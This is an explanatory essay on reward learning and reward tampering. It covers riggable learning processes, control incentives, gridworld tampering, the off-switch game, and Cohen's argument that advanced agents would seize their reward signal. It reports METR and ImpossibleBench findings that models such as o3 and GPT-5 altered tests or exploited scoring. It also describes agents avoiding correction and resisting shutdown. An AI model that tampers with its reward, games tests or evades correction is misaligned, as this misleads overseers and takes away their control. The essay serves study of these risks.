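| All four, 1/4 each | ½u_B + ½u_D | ½u_B + ½u_D | unriggable but influenceable |
| μ_BD for certain | u_B | u_D | riggable |

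If the parents always agree, η assigns u_B to μ_BB and u_D to μ_DD. The child discovers which world it lives in by asking either parent.

If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child already knows both answers, so it learns nothing about the world by asking. It chooses its own career by choosing which parent to ask. It asks the mother and gets 10, whereas asking the father would have given it 1.

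When all four environments are equally likely, the child can't change the odds, because each parent says "banker" half the time. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the process is still influenceable by assuming that a suitable η exists and deriving a contradiction.

1. The child asks the mother and hears "banker". That leaves μ_BB and μ_BD, equally likely, and the process now gives u_B probability 1. So the average of η(u_B | μ_BB) and η(u_B | μ_BD) is 1. Neither can exceed 1, so η(u_B | μ_BD) = 1.
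2. The child asks the father and hears "doctor". That leaves μ_BD and μ_DD, and the process gives u_D probability 1. By the same reasoning, η(u_D | μ_BD) = 1.
3. In μ_BD, then, u_B and u_D would each have probability 1, which is impossible.

When the parents disagree, there is no right career for the child to discover. In general, the mother says "banker" with probability P(μ_BB) + P(μ_BD) and the father with probability P(μ_BB) + P(μ_DB). The process is therefore unriggable exactly when μ_BD and μ_DB are equally likely, and uninfluenceable only when both are impossible.

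Replying to Armstrong, Ryan Carey guessed that uninfluenceability is like the decision having no effect on the utility function in any individual case, and that the other condition is like it having no effect on average. The example of the parents fits his guess. Switching from the father to the mother changes the utility function from u_D to u_B in μ_BD and from u_B to u_D in μ_DB, so the effects cancel on average if μ_BD and μ_DB are equally likely.

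As with Ann and Bob's party, probabilities alone don't determine the effects in individual cases. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a follow-up post from 2021, illustrates this with a ghost that has a view about the child's career. Once the child has chosen a parent, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. If the ghost favours each career with probability 1/2, the child hears "banker" half the time from either parent, just as before. But now the other parent would have given the same answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. The ghost example is a special case of a partial converse. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected functions.

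### Why the expected utility function is a martingale

In an unriggable process, the expected utility function is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. The usual example of a martingale is a gambler's money in a fair game.

At a partial history k, every plan leads to the same expected function, so we can write it as ū(k) without mentioning a plan. Suppose the agent now takes some action b and observes o. Some plans begin with b, and they lead to ū(k) on average like all the others. So, for every action b,

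ū(k) = Σ_o P(o | k, b) ū(k, b, o)

Observations can move the expected function, but no action can move it in a direction that the agent chooses in advance.

Suppose a robot that can't forge the slip can look up the price of grain in the morning. The price is high on 40 per cent of days. On those days the owner writes "wheat" with probability 0.6, and on other days with probability 0.1. Before the robot looks, u_wheat has weight 0.3. Afterwards the weight is 0.6 or 0.1, and its average is still 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. When the robot reads the slip at noon, the weight jumps to 1 or 0, and its average is again the weight before the jump. For a robot that can forge the slip, the morning weight isn't well defined, because it is 0.3 if the robot will leave the slip alone and 1 if it will write "wheat". That is a good reason to define ρ on complete histories only, as Armstrong and colleagues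 do.

*Learning and manipulating learning* describes this property as conservation of expected evidence. Suppose a coin that has been tossed but not yet seen determines which of two utility functions counts. If the agent looks, it becomes certain of one function or the other, with equal probability. If it doesn't look, it keeps an even mixture of the two. The average is the same either way, so the agent can choose how much to learn without breaking the rule. It would break the rule by turning the coin to heads, because that would shift the average toward one function.

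The post has a less obvious case, in which an AI system must learn whether people want cake or death from two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The system can manipulate the outcome if it accepts a guard's answer only once it is sure that guard is honest, even though this process sounds careful. For example, it may be nearly sure the red guard is honest and expect to hear "cake", while death is much easier to supply. It can then avoid ever becoming sure, or take control of the guard and force it to give the other answer. By contrast, asking a guard at random and taking the answer as true counts as proper learning, although the guard will be the liar half the time. The conditions test whether the agent learns some fact about the world, but a designer still has to make sure it is the right fact.

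### What an unriggable process still allows

An agent may be unable to change the probability of ending up with each utility function, yet still be able to change what determines which one it gets. For example, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, which contains an earlier version of the definition, describes an agent that randomises its own preferences because the real way of learning them is slow or incomplete.

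Suppose the farm robot can't choose which word to write on the slip, but it may spin a wheel once, without penalty, and copy the result. The wheel stops at "wheat" three times in ten, and the owner leaves a completed slip alone. Spinning and waiting both lead to the expected function 0.3u_wheat + 0.7u_barley, so the process is unriggable. The robot earns 5.3 by waiting and 5.8 by spinning, because spinning gives it an answer without the delay. So it spins, and the crop matches the word the owner would have written only 58 per cent of the time. In a starker example from Armstrong and colleagues, a chess player reverses its goal because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

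Unriggability is also fragile without uninfluenceability, as *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out. Suppose all four of the parents' environments start out equally likely, and the child then finds its mother's diary, which raises the probability that she will answer "banker" to 0.8 and leaves the father's probabilities unchanged. Asking her is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, while asking him is still worth 5.5, so the child can again steer the result by choosing whom to ask. Strictly, a model that includes the diary was riggable from the start, because the definition covers every partial history. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would have changed the child's expectations of both parents' answers equally.

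### Giving up reward under every utility function

Suppose that the child from the earlier example still knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", but asking the mother now reduces its utility by 1, whichever utility function applies.

| | Score under u_B | Score under u_D | Function it ends up with | Score it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | u_B | 9 |
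| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | u_D | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both functions. The child asks the mother anyway, because it compares 9 with 1, and it would do so for any penalty below 9. Armstrong and colleagues say that a plan a sacrifices reward with certainty to a plan a′ if, under every utility function the process might select, every history that can follow a′ scores strictly higher than every history that can follow a.

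A farm robot that forges "wheat" does this too. Forging "wheat" and planting wheat scores 9 under u_wheat and −1 under u_barley, while planting wheat at once scores 10 and 0. The robot accepts a score 1 lower under either function to make sure that u_wheat is the one that applies.

By Proposition 6, a plan that maximises expected utility under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. The proof is short when there are only two utility functions, u_B and u_D. Suppose the best plan a did sacrifice reward with certainty to another plan a′. The expected utility function is the same under both plans, so the probability p of ending up with u_B is also the same. Let g_B be a number below every possible score for a′ under u_B and above every possible score for a under u_B, and define g_D similarly for u_D. Then the average score is above p·g_B + (1 − p)·g_D for a′ and below it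 for a, which contradicts the assumption that a is the best plan. Armstrong and colleagues extend the argument to any number of functions.

By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling of its utility functions makes the best plan sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each utility function with another without changing the rule that assigns labels to histories. It is affine if it preserves mixtures, so that it replaces a half-and-half mixture of two utility functions with the half-and-half mixture of their replacements.

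In the example with the two parents and no charge, the proof's construction replaces u_B with a function that gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and u_D with one that gives −1 and 0 respectively. Both new functions favour asking the father by 1. But asking the mother still selects the first function and earns 1, while asking the father selects the second and earns 0, so the child asks the mother.

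The theorem guarantees only that a riggable process would cause this kind of loss for some set of utility functions. With the original functions and no charge, the child who asks its mother sacrifices nothing, since each function scores both questions equally. But a designer who doesn't know in advance what the agent will be learning about can't rely on having a harmless set. Armstrong and colleagues also found that agents made wasted trips to a parent in gridworld simulations, and they propose a repair that uses whatever function a default policy would have led to.

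### How much protection the conditions give

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* doubts that the mathematical property called uninfluenceability deserves its name. In the commenter's example, the utility function counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles, and the process selects this function with probability 1 whatever happens. The process passes both tests, since no plan can change its result, but the agent still has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that induce smiling. The example is sound. The theorems protect only the choice of utility function, not a person whose state of mind affects the score in some other way. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) likewise lists Armstrong and colleagues' condition among methods focused on reward tampering, and treats the reward function as one of several "delicate" parts of the world that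 need protection.

The same commenter objects that the conditions apply to the agent's learning process and prior, and suggests that a designer might do better to constrain the environment first. If people's answers can be influenced, a prior that makes the learning process uninfluenceable may contain strange assumptions about the world.

People's preferences also change over time, which the parents' single answer leaves out. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose reward function can change at every step. A policy influences the person if the probability distribution over the person's sequence of reward functions differs from the one under an inaction policy, which does nothing. Unriggability instead compares all plans with one another and considers only the expected final function. Like unriggability,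 though, the new test compares probabilities, so it would not detect a swap that leaves every probability unchanged.

One example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that an agent with a fixed utility function can still change what people want. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then come to hate it. If the assistant scores everything by Derek's initial wishes, its actions can't change its utility function. Its best policy is still to push him into poetry and keep him there, at −10 per step by his own later judgement.

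There may also be no fact for η to pick out. In the discussion of *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one commenter argues that people's preferences about long-term outcomes probably don't exist in enough detail at the start, and appear only after long reflection. Another replies that those values are already implicit in the algorithm the brain runs, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to care about the result of the reflection. Carroll and colleagues suspect that there is no single correct way to combine a person's changing reward functions. If they are right, a designer can still specify η and get an uninfluenceable process, but would be deciding what the person should count as wanting.

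A small new ability can make an agent's process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that grants access to users who supply a password. Its process is uninfluenceable until it gains the ability to send users messages. It could use messages to ask for the password, but it gets more reward by telling every user the password and then letting them in. Whether a user knows the password, which the bot could previously only learn, now depends on the bot's own actions.

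Armstrong and colleagues similarly expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running, because the agent can influence those people. Designers who want an unriggable process must therefore specify many details correctly in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", and they cannot correct mistakes later. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a process could be "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to change while the agent is running.

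## When does an agent gain by changing the record or its score?

Under the ordinary objective, a farm robot that forges "wheat" and plants wheat scores 10 − 1 = 9. If it waits and reads the slip, it averages 5.3. Forging therefore gains it 3.7, and would still be better at any penalty below 4.7. But the two plans also differ in ways besides the slip's contents, since waiting involves a delay, forging incurs a penalty, and they can lead to different crops. To find out whether the robot gains from changing the slip itself, we have to hold the rest of its plan constant.

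### An incentive that works through one variable

*Agent Incentives* does this with a nested counterfactual. Everitt and colleagues start from an optimal policy and give one variable, X, the value it would have had under some other decision d. Apart from the effects of that change, everything else stays as the optimal policy makes it. There is an **instrumental control incentive** on X if, for every optimal policy, some such d gives

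E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

where both averages take account of what the agent knows when it decides.

On the farm, X is the slip. The optimal plan is to forge "wheat" on the slip and plant wheat, and d can be planting wheat at once, which leaves the slip alone. Scoring the forger's wheat field by the owner's own word gives the average of 2 found earlier. Because this differs from the optimal plan's 9, the robot has an instrumental control incentive on the slip. All 7 points of the difference come from the word on the slip.

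In a post on incentives from their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the same idea by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility.

This definition ignores any penalty for controlling the variable. Suppose the penalty for forgery rises to 5. Forging now scores 5, so the best plan is to wait. But if a waiting robot found the word "wheat" that a forger would have left, it would plant wheat and score 9.5 instead of its usual average of 5.3. The incentive is still there, although the robot no longer acts on it. The same post mentions a related test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, based on whether the agent would act differently if its decision couldn't influence the variable. With a penalty of 1 it would,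 because a robot that can't affect the slip waits instead of forging, but with a penalty of 5 it would wait in both cases. The second test is therefore better for predicting what the robot will do, although simply comparing the plans' scores also works.

### What a graph can rule out

Under both tests, an instrumental control incentive on X is possible only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The farm graph has the path A → R → U, so an incentive on the slip is possible.

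The incentive can arise only if the graph has directed paths from A to X and from X to U. If there is no directed path from A to X, changing the decision leaves X unchanged for every value of the noise, so X_d = X. If there is no directed path from X to U, changing X leaves U unchanged. In both cases U_{X_d} = U for every value of the noise, so the averages are equal. The test requires no probabilities or payoffs, so it is useful early in a design, before anyone has measured anything.

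A path doesn't prove that the incentive exists. If both words on the slip gave wheat 10 and barley 4, a modeller could still draw the arrow from R to U, but the function for U would ignore the word and the robot would have no reason to touch the slip. Everitt and colleagues prove, as they did for useful observations, that for every graph with such a path, some set of numbers makes the incentive real. But the graph cannot show how strong an incentive is. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a paper on why capable agents might resist human override, concedes a similar limit in its own argument, since knowing the direction of an incentive without its size does not give a prediction.

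The control incentive is easy to confuse with the value of control and the value of information. The value of control is how much more utility the agent could get if it could choose the function for X. A robot that can't reach the desk gets 5.3 by waiting and would get 10 if it could decide what the owner writes, so the value of controlling the slip is 4.7. But the robot has no instrumental control incentive, because nothing it does affects the slip. An agent can also have a control incentive when the value of information is zero. In the earlier example, the owner would give 5 for wheat and 4 for barley even after writing "barley", so reading the slip was useless. Planting wheat at once averages 6.5 there, but forging "wheat" first still gives 9.

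An agent can also do harm with no incentive of this kind. For example, a robot's wheat field might draw pigeons onto a neighbour's land. If nobody deducts anything for pigeons, there is no path from the pigeons to U, so the robot gains nothing by attracting them.

The test also assumes a single decision, with nobody else adapting to it. The farm meets that condition because A is the whole plan. The actor-critic system in the post on incentives does not. In that system, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them by predicting the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's score, which in the graph doesn't depend on what later happens in the world. By the single-agent definition, the actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world. It still acts as though it had one, because the critic adapts its scores to the real rewards.

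### Changing the function that computes the score

In reinforcement learning, a program calculates the agent's reward, here U. The program often runs on a nearby computer, and people may update it as they find mistakes. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish the function people intended from the one the program currently implements. In this notation, the intended function is the hidden goal Θ, and the one implemented at time t is the record R_t.

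Certain versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. In experiments from the 1950s, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that activated it until they forgot to eat. A hypothetical agent that receives updates from its manufacturer by radio could write its own update that always sets its reward to the maximum.

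The running example is a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Two squares on the board hold the weights that the implemented function gives to diamonds and to rocks:

U_t = w_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + w_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

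Each weight switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its square. Another square represents the user, and stepping there sets the weights to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The weights start out wrong and reward rocks.

The agent's first action can affect later rewards by these paths:

```
through the task          A1 --> S2 --> U2
                          A1 --> S2 --> S3 --> U3

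through the function      A1 --> R2 --> U2
                          A1 --> R2 --> R3 --> U3
```

The designers want the agent to use only the first pair, because the user cares about what happens to the rocks and diamonds. An agent that maximises the rewards it receives has no reason to prefer that pair. The optimal agent sets both weights to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it receives 3 at every step, while the intended function would give 1 − 2 = −1.

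The agent can also go wrong by avoiding correction. If it walks around the user's square, nobody corrects its weights, and it keeps a function it would otherwise have lost. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering too, because they define tampering as breaking the conditions under which people expected the implemented function to match the intended one. Here, those conditions are that the agent doesn't avoid the user or step on the weights. A farm robot would be tampering in the same sense if it hid the owner's pencil at noon to keep the old slip in force.

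Nobody can therefore detect tampering from the gridworld's rules alone, because someone has to decide that two of its squares are a reward function rather than ordinary squares. An ordinary description of the gridworld would contain the same squares, moves and rewards, and in that description the agent with both weights at +1 is playing well.

### Changing what the function receives

An agent that can't change its reward function may still be able to feed it false inputs. A self-driving car might stop driving after finding a fault in its satellite receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. This is sometimes called the delusion box problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent builds a box around itself and controls all the inputs to its reward function.

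In the second version of the gridworld, the reward function has no view of the whole board. It sees what the agent sees, which is the four squares above and to the right of it, and it pays for each diamond in the latest view of the goal area. There are again two special squares. One adds a fake diamond to the view and the other a fake rock, like small pictures taped to a camera lens, and the pictures stay in place as the agent moves. If C is the condition of the lens and O the view, the extra path is

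```
A1 --> C2 --> O2 --> U2
```

The intended task takes two moves, one up and one to the right, which put the real diamond in the goal area. The agent that maximises its reward instead visits the fake-diamond square until all four squares of its view contain a diamond, then walks to the goal area and looks at it. (A fifth picture would clear the lens, so it stops at four.)

Keeping the record safe doesn't block this path. Suppose the farm robot can't reach the slip, but the owner judges the field from a photograph that the robot can retouch. The robot's learning process is uninfluenceable, but the robot can still gain by retouching the photograph.

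Sharing a camera with the reward function restrains the gridworld agent a little, because every fake diamond covers something the agent might need to see. Separate cameras would remove this restraint. Everitt and colleagues also distinguish input tampering from exploiting a bad reward function. If the function mistakenly rewards an empty field, a robot can leave the field empty without altering any observations of it.

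One possible remedy is a reward function that uses the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and rewards the agent only if it has done exactly what a reliable plan for the task requires. Such a function exists whenever such a plan does, but a designer who already had the plan could program the agent to follow it. Another remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera image. An agent that taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can know that the diamond isn't real, so it would get no reward for the picture. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly. If one version of the agent's model represents "90 per cent sure of the first state" as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version represents it as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function will encourage opposite behaviour.

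Remedies for function tampering change which record is used, for example to the current one or the one that would have existed without the agent.

### An agent that must find out where its reward comes from

In the gridworld analysis, the agent starts with a correct graph. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that has to discover the graph itself, and argues that a very capable one would find the path through its own reward signal and use it. Cohen discusses most of the argument's premises in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

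The argument generously assumes that a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives it as reward. In everything the agent has seen, the numbers on the box and in the image have been equal. So two hypotheses fit its past perfectly: the distal model, in which it is rewarded for the number on the box, and the proximal model, in which it is rewarded for the number in the image.

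The argument works only if the agent thinks of both. Its first premise is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do. Cohen accepts that an agent can do some narrow tasks well without forming such hypotheses, but he thinks an agent must form them if it has to learn as it goes what each new situation requires.

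The agent must also care which hypothesis is right. The premise is that it plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. A test that takes little effort is worthwhile if the hypotheses have comparable odds and the agent has a long future, but not if one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and only five rewards remain. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this premise and sees that as a reason it might be safe, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

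The third premise is that the distal model doesn't start out vastly more plausible than the proximal one. This fails for a program that only plays chess, because "winning is rewarded" is far simpler than a theory involving a planet, a computer and people who might interfere with it. But an agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers for its work can add the proximal hypothesis with little added complexity.

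A designer might try to settle the matter by covering the box with the wrong number a few times during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen replies in Hear This Idea that a slightly amended proximal model would still fit, in which reward is what the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button. Enough amendments might make that model too complicated for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to look into this.

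The fourth premise is that the agent gives up little by experimenting. The agent can slip a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment can show that the reward follows the number on the box rather than the number the camera sees, because the reward reaches the agent only through the camera. Cohen and colleagues make the general point that the agent can never separate the message from what the message was about.

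The premises so far imply only that the agent learns it can gain reward by controlling the camera image. The remaining two concern how far it would go. The first is that the agent has some way to secure lasting control of the signal, which an agent that can only move chess pieces does not. The second, as Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* gives it, is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one at any game it is possible to win. Here the suboptimal opponents are the people who might switch the agent off. From all this, Cohen and his co-authors concluded in an article for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The threat is that the agent would compete with people for resources. An agent that could raise its chance of a perfect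 signal from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 would use whatever energy that took, and the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes people left without enough to grow food.

The podcast's host wasn't persuaded by this last part. He said an agent able to build defences against comets could surely edit its own code, which seems much easier. Cohen answered that the proximal model rates actions by the number the camera records, and editing the code wouldn't raise that number. Even under a model that located the reward in a memory cell, a quick edit wouldn't be enough, because somebody would notice and shut the agent down the next day. This answer assumes the agent cares about rewards far into the future. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways around the argument, including myopia (considering only rewards in the near future), imitation of people and aversion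 to risk, but they have concerns about each.

The premises about hypotheses and about experiments that lose the agent little reward are much easier to accept than the ones about winning. An agent could satisfy the first four premises, learn that a sheet of paper raises its reward, and still be unable to stop people from removing the paper.

### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

So far the agent has maximised U by definition. But Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training a system with reward doesn't necessarily make it seek reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, so the system may learn to do what was rewarded without representing the reward at all.

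Suppose the farm robot is trained over many seasons with the desk locked, and rewarded with U. Training could produce a robot that seeks a high score or one that plants what the owner has written. Both wait for the slip and average 5.3, so we can't tell them apart by their training scores. When somebody leaves the desk unlocked, the first robot forges "wheat". The graph contains the path A → R → U for both robots, but the second may work out that forgery would score 9 and still leave the slip alone because, unlike the first, it doesn't have U as its objective.

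Even if Turner's objection is right, the second sort of system might still interfere with its reward process. His essay includes a remark by Quintin Pope that an AI system would probably seek control of its reward button so that nobody could use it to change the system's values. The system would then be controlling the button to protect a goal other than reward.

Cohen answers that a system can't ignore reward if its tasks are varied enough. In Hear This Idea he imagines an agent that plays an unfamiliar video game fifty times and then moves on to another. The agent can't learn everything about what counts as success in the next game from its habits in earlier ones, so to score well it has to guess what the game rewards, test the guess, and act on it. Even if training produced the agent by random mutation, it would have to reason this way, and on this view why it does so wouldn't affect what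 it does.

This answers part of the objection. It gives good reason to expect that a very general agent will model where its reward comes from, but it doesn't show that the agent will want reward it gets by tampering. A player who learns each new game's rules quickly and refuses to cheat would do just as well as one willing to cheat in any game where cheating is impossible. The player who refuses pursues something closer to the score it would have had without cheating. If cheating was possible in training and raised the reward, then training will have strengthened it, on Turner's account as much as on Cohen's. A lot therefore depends on whether systems get chances to cheat in training, and on what they do when they get them later.

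### Agents that raise a score without doing the task

In June 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published some of the clearest evidence of agents exploiting their scoring. It gave agents automatically scored programming and research tasks and looked for runs in which the agent had exploited the scoring or the set-up instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's model o3 did this in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, and in under 1 per cent of its runs on a larger and more general set. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the first set because the model could see the whole scoring function. METR afterwards asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no each time.

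It can be hard to tell cheating from honest success. *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 paper by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, addresses this by changing the tests in programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. No honest solution can pass, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. On one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Models sometimes cheated by altering the tests, which corresponds to changing the record. They also wrote code that met the tests but ignored the instructions, which exploits the scoring without changing it.

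Neither result settles the dispute between Turner and Cohen. A model that had learned to make tests pass, with no notion of reward, would behave the same way, and nobody was rewarding these models while they took the tests. But for someone who has to rely on the score, how often models behave this way matters more than which explanation is right.

METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how much less informative a score can become when a model cheats. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for Sol was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not regard the figures as robust.

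## What changes if the record is only evidence of a hidden goal?

So far, forging the slip has raised the score because the score depends on the word written there. Suppose instead that the owner has a settled wish, Θ, and that the slip is only an attempt to write it down. The payoffs are the same as before, but they now depend on Θ rather than the word on the slip. This is the hidden-goal objective, E[u_Θ(S_a)].

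The graph is easiest to read if we split the day into a morning decision A1 (wait, forge or plant) and a noon planting decision A2. The dotted line is an information link.

```
   A1 -------> R <------- Θ
   |           :          |
   |           v          |
   |           A2         |
   |           |          |
   |           v          v
   +---------> S -------> U
```

The graph has no arrow from R to U. The slip and the score still tend to agree, because Θ influences both, but changing the slip no longer changes the function that scores the field.

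### Planting by a slip that is usually right

Let the owner want wheat with probability 0.3, and let an untouched slip be right 90 per cent of the time. There are four possible combinations:

| Word on the slip | Owner wants wheat | Owner wants barley | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheat | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| barley | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

If the robot reads "wheat", its probability that the owner wants wheat rises from 0.3 to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. If it reads "barley", its probability that the owner wants barley rises to about 0.95. In both cases it does best to plant the crop it has read, which earns 0.27 × 10 + 0.63 × 4 = 5.22 on average. Subtracting 0.5 for the delay makes waiting worth 4.72.

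Planting wheat at once is still worth 3. Forging "wheat" and then planting wheat is worth 3 − 1 = 2. A forged slip has "wheat" on it whatever the owner wants, so the robot has lost 1 and destroyed its evidence, and its probability for wheat stays at 0.3. Forging was the best plan under the ordinary objective, but it is now worse than not looking at the slip. Waiting is the best plan as long as the slip is right more than about 60 per cent of the time.

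This assumes that the robot treats its own forgery as a forgery. Suppose a programmer writes a routine that treats every slip as 90 per cent reliable, and then a planner that maximises the score the routine will predict. Forging "wheat" raises the routine's probability for wheat to 0.79, so the planner values the forgery at 7.94 − 1 = 6.94 and prefers it to waiting. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, call this a direct data corruption incentive, because the agent corrupts the data to mislead the program that predicts its reward. A Bayesian agent with a correct model of forgery has no such incentive, since it can't expect its actions to shift its beliefs in a direction chosen beforehand.

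### The only reason to touch the data

Everitt and colleagues use the name "direct learning" for agents that maximise the intended utility function and treat whatever the user supplies as data about it. They prove that, under three assumptions, such an agent can have only one reason to influence the data, which is to make them more informative about Θ. Each assumption is a missing arrow. In the farm's terms:

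- The slip affects the outcome only through the robot's own decisions (no arrow from R to S).
- The owner's wish has no influence on how the field behaves (no arrow from Θ to S).
- The score doesn't depend on the slip (no arrow from R to U).

Because there are no arrows from R to S or from R to U, the slip can affect the score only through A2. Only the robot acts on the slip, so it can gain from the slip only by learning something. Because there is no arrow from Θ to S, it can learn only the owner's wish.

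These assumptions can fail. Suppose a seed merchant also reads the slip and pays the farm 5 whenever it says "wheat". The slip now affects the outcome directly, so a robot that has read "barley" would gain by changing the word to "wheat", even though it still plants barley. Or suppose the owner wants barley because part of the field floods, so the owner's wishes carry information about the soil. The robot might then write the wrong word to see whether the owner objects, because the reaction would reveal where the field floods. Finally, if the grader sometimes uses the slip instead of the owner's wish, the path from A1 through R to U returns, and forging beats waiting once this happens on more than about 44 per cent of days.

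The result also permits some unpleasant behaviour when all three assumptions hold. A perfectly reliable slip would be worth 5.8, so the robot would give up as much as 0.58 to improve the owner's accuracy, perhaps by providing a quiet room. It would gain even more by pressing the owner at breakfast until it got a reliable answer, which is worth 5.8 compared with 4.72 for waiting, because this also avoids the delay. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. A utility function that included the owner's distress would discourage this, but u_wheat and u_barley include only crops and costs, and the robot can't learn about a concern that its designer left out.

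In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, a direct learning agent that knows the user's corrections are trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. If the designers add an untrustworthy source of corrections, the agent doesn't update on it. The designers want both behaviours, provided the agent is right about which source to trust.

### A game in which only one player knows the goal

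So far the owner has written the slip without thinking about who will read it. People who know that a machine is learning from them may act differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person and the machine as players in a single game. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's goal from what they do.) A random draw sets the starting state and Θ. Only the person sees Θ, but both players know the distribution it came from. At each step, both see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. The same utility function, u_Θ, scores them both, so the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn, without a separate reward for either.

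In one of their examples, a person and a machine make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two items, in any mixture of paperclips and staples. The machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth Θ and a staple 1 − Θ. Suppose Θ = 0.52. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a machine that took this as a sign of a strong preference for paperclips would make 90 of them, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person does better to give up 0.04 and make one of each, as long as the machine interprets this as a sign of near-indifference between the two.

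Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is generally not the best way to teach. They also prove that the machine can play optimally while remembering only the current state and its current probabilities for Θ, which makes the best pair of strategies much easier to compute than in most games with private information. However, this pair is best for players who can coordinate perfectly before the person sees Θ. Real people may not be able to do this, so the machine may misinterpret their actions.

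### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) apply this idea to a machine that a person may want to stop. The machine is considering an action but does not know its value to the person, U_a. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), nature draws U_a, as in Harsanyi's games.

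Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.4 and −5 with probability 0.6. Acting at once is worth 4 − 3 = 1. A person who never errs allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −5, so deferring is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4.

In general, let G be the average contribution of the good cases (here 4) and L the average loss from the bad ones (here 3). Acting is worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and deferring to a perfect person is worth G. Deferring therefore gains L over acting and G over switching off. Its advantage over the better of the two is the smaller of G and L. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad cases. The gain from reading the slip was the smaller of two terms for the same reason.

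Waiting helps only if the person's choice is evidence about U_a. If lightning stopped the machine at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of G − L, so it would never be better than both acting and switching off.

People make mistakes, of course. If the person errs with probability e in either kind of case, deferring is worth

(1 − e)G − eL = 4 − 7e

and this exceeds 1 only if e is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. In general, a machine that would otherwise act defers only if e is below L/(G + L). A machine that is certain its action is good has L = 0, so it defers only to someone who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a matching conclusion: with a boundedly rational person, a machine has to be uncertain if it is to leave its switch alone.

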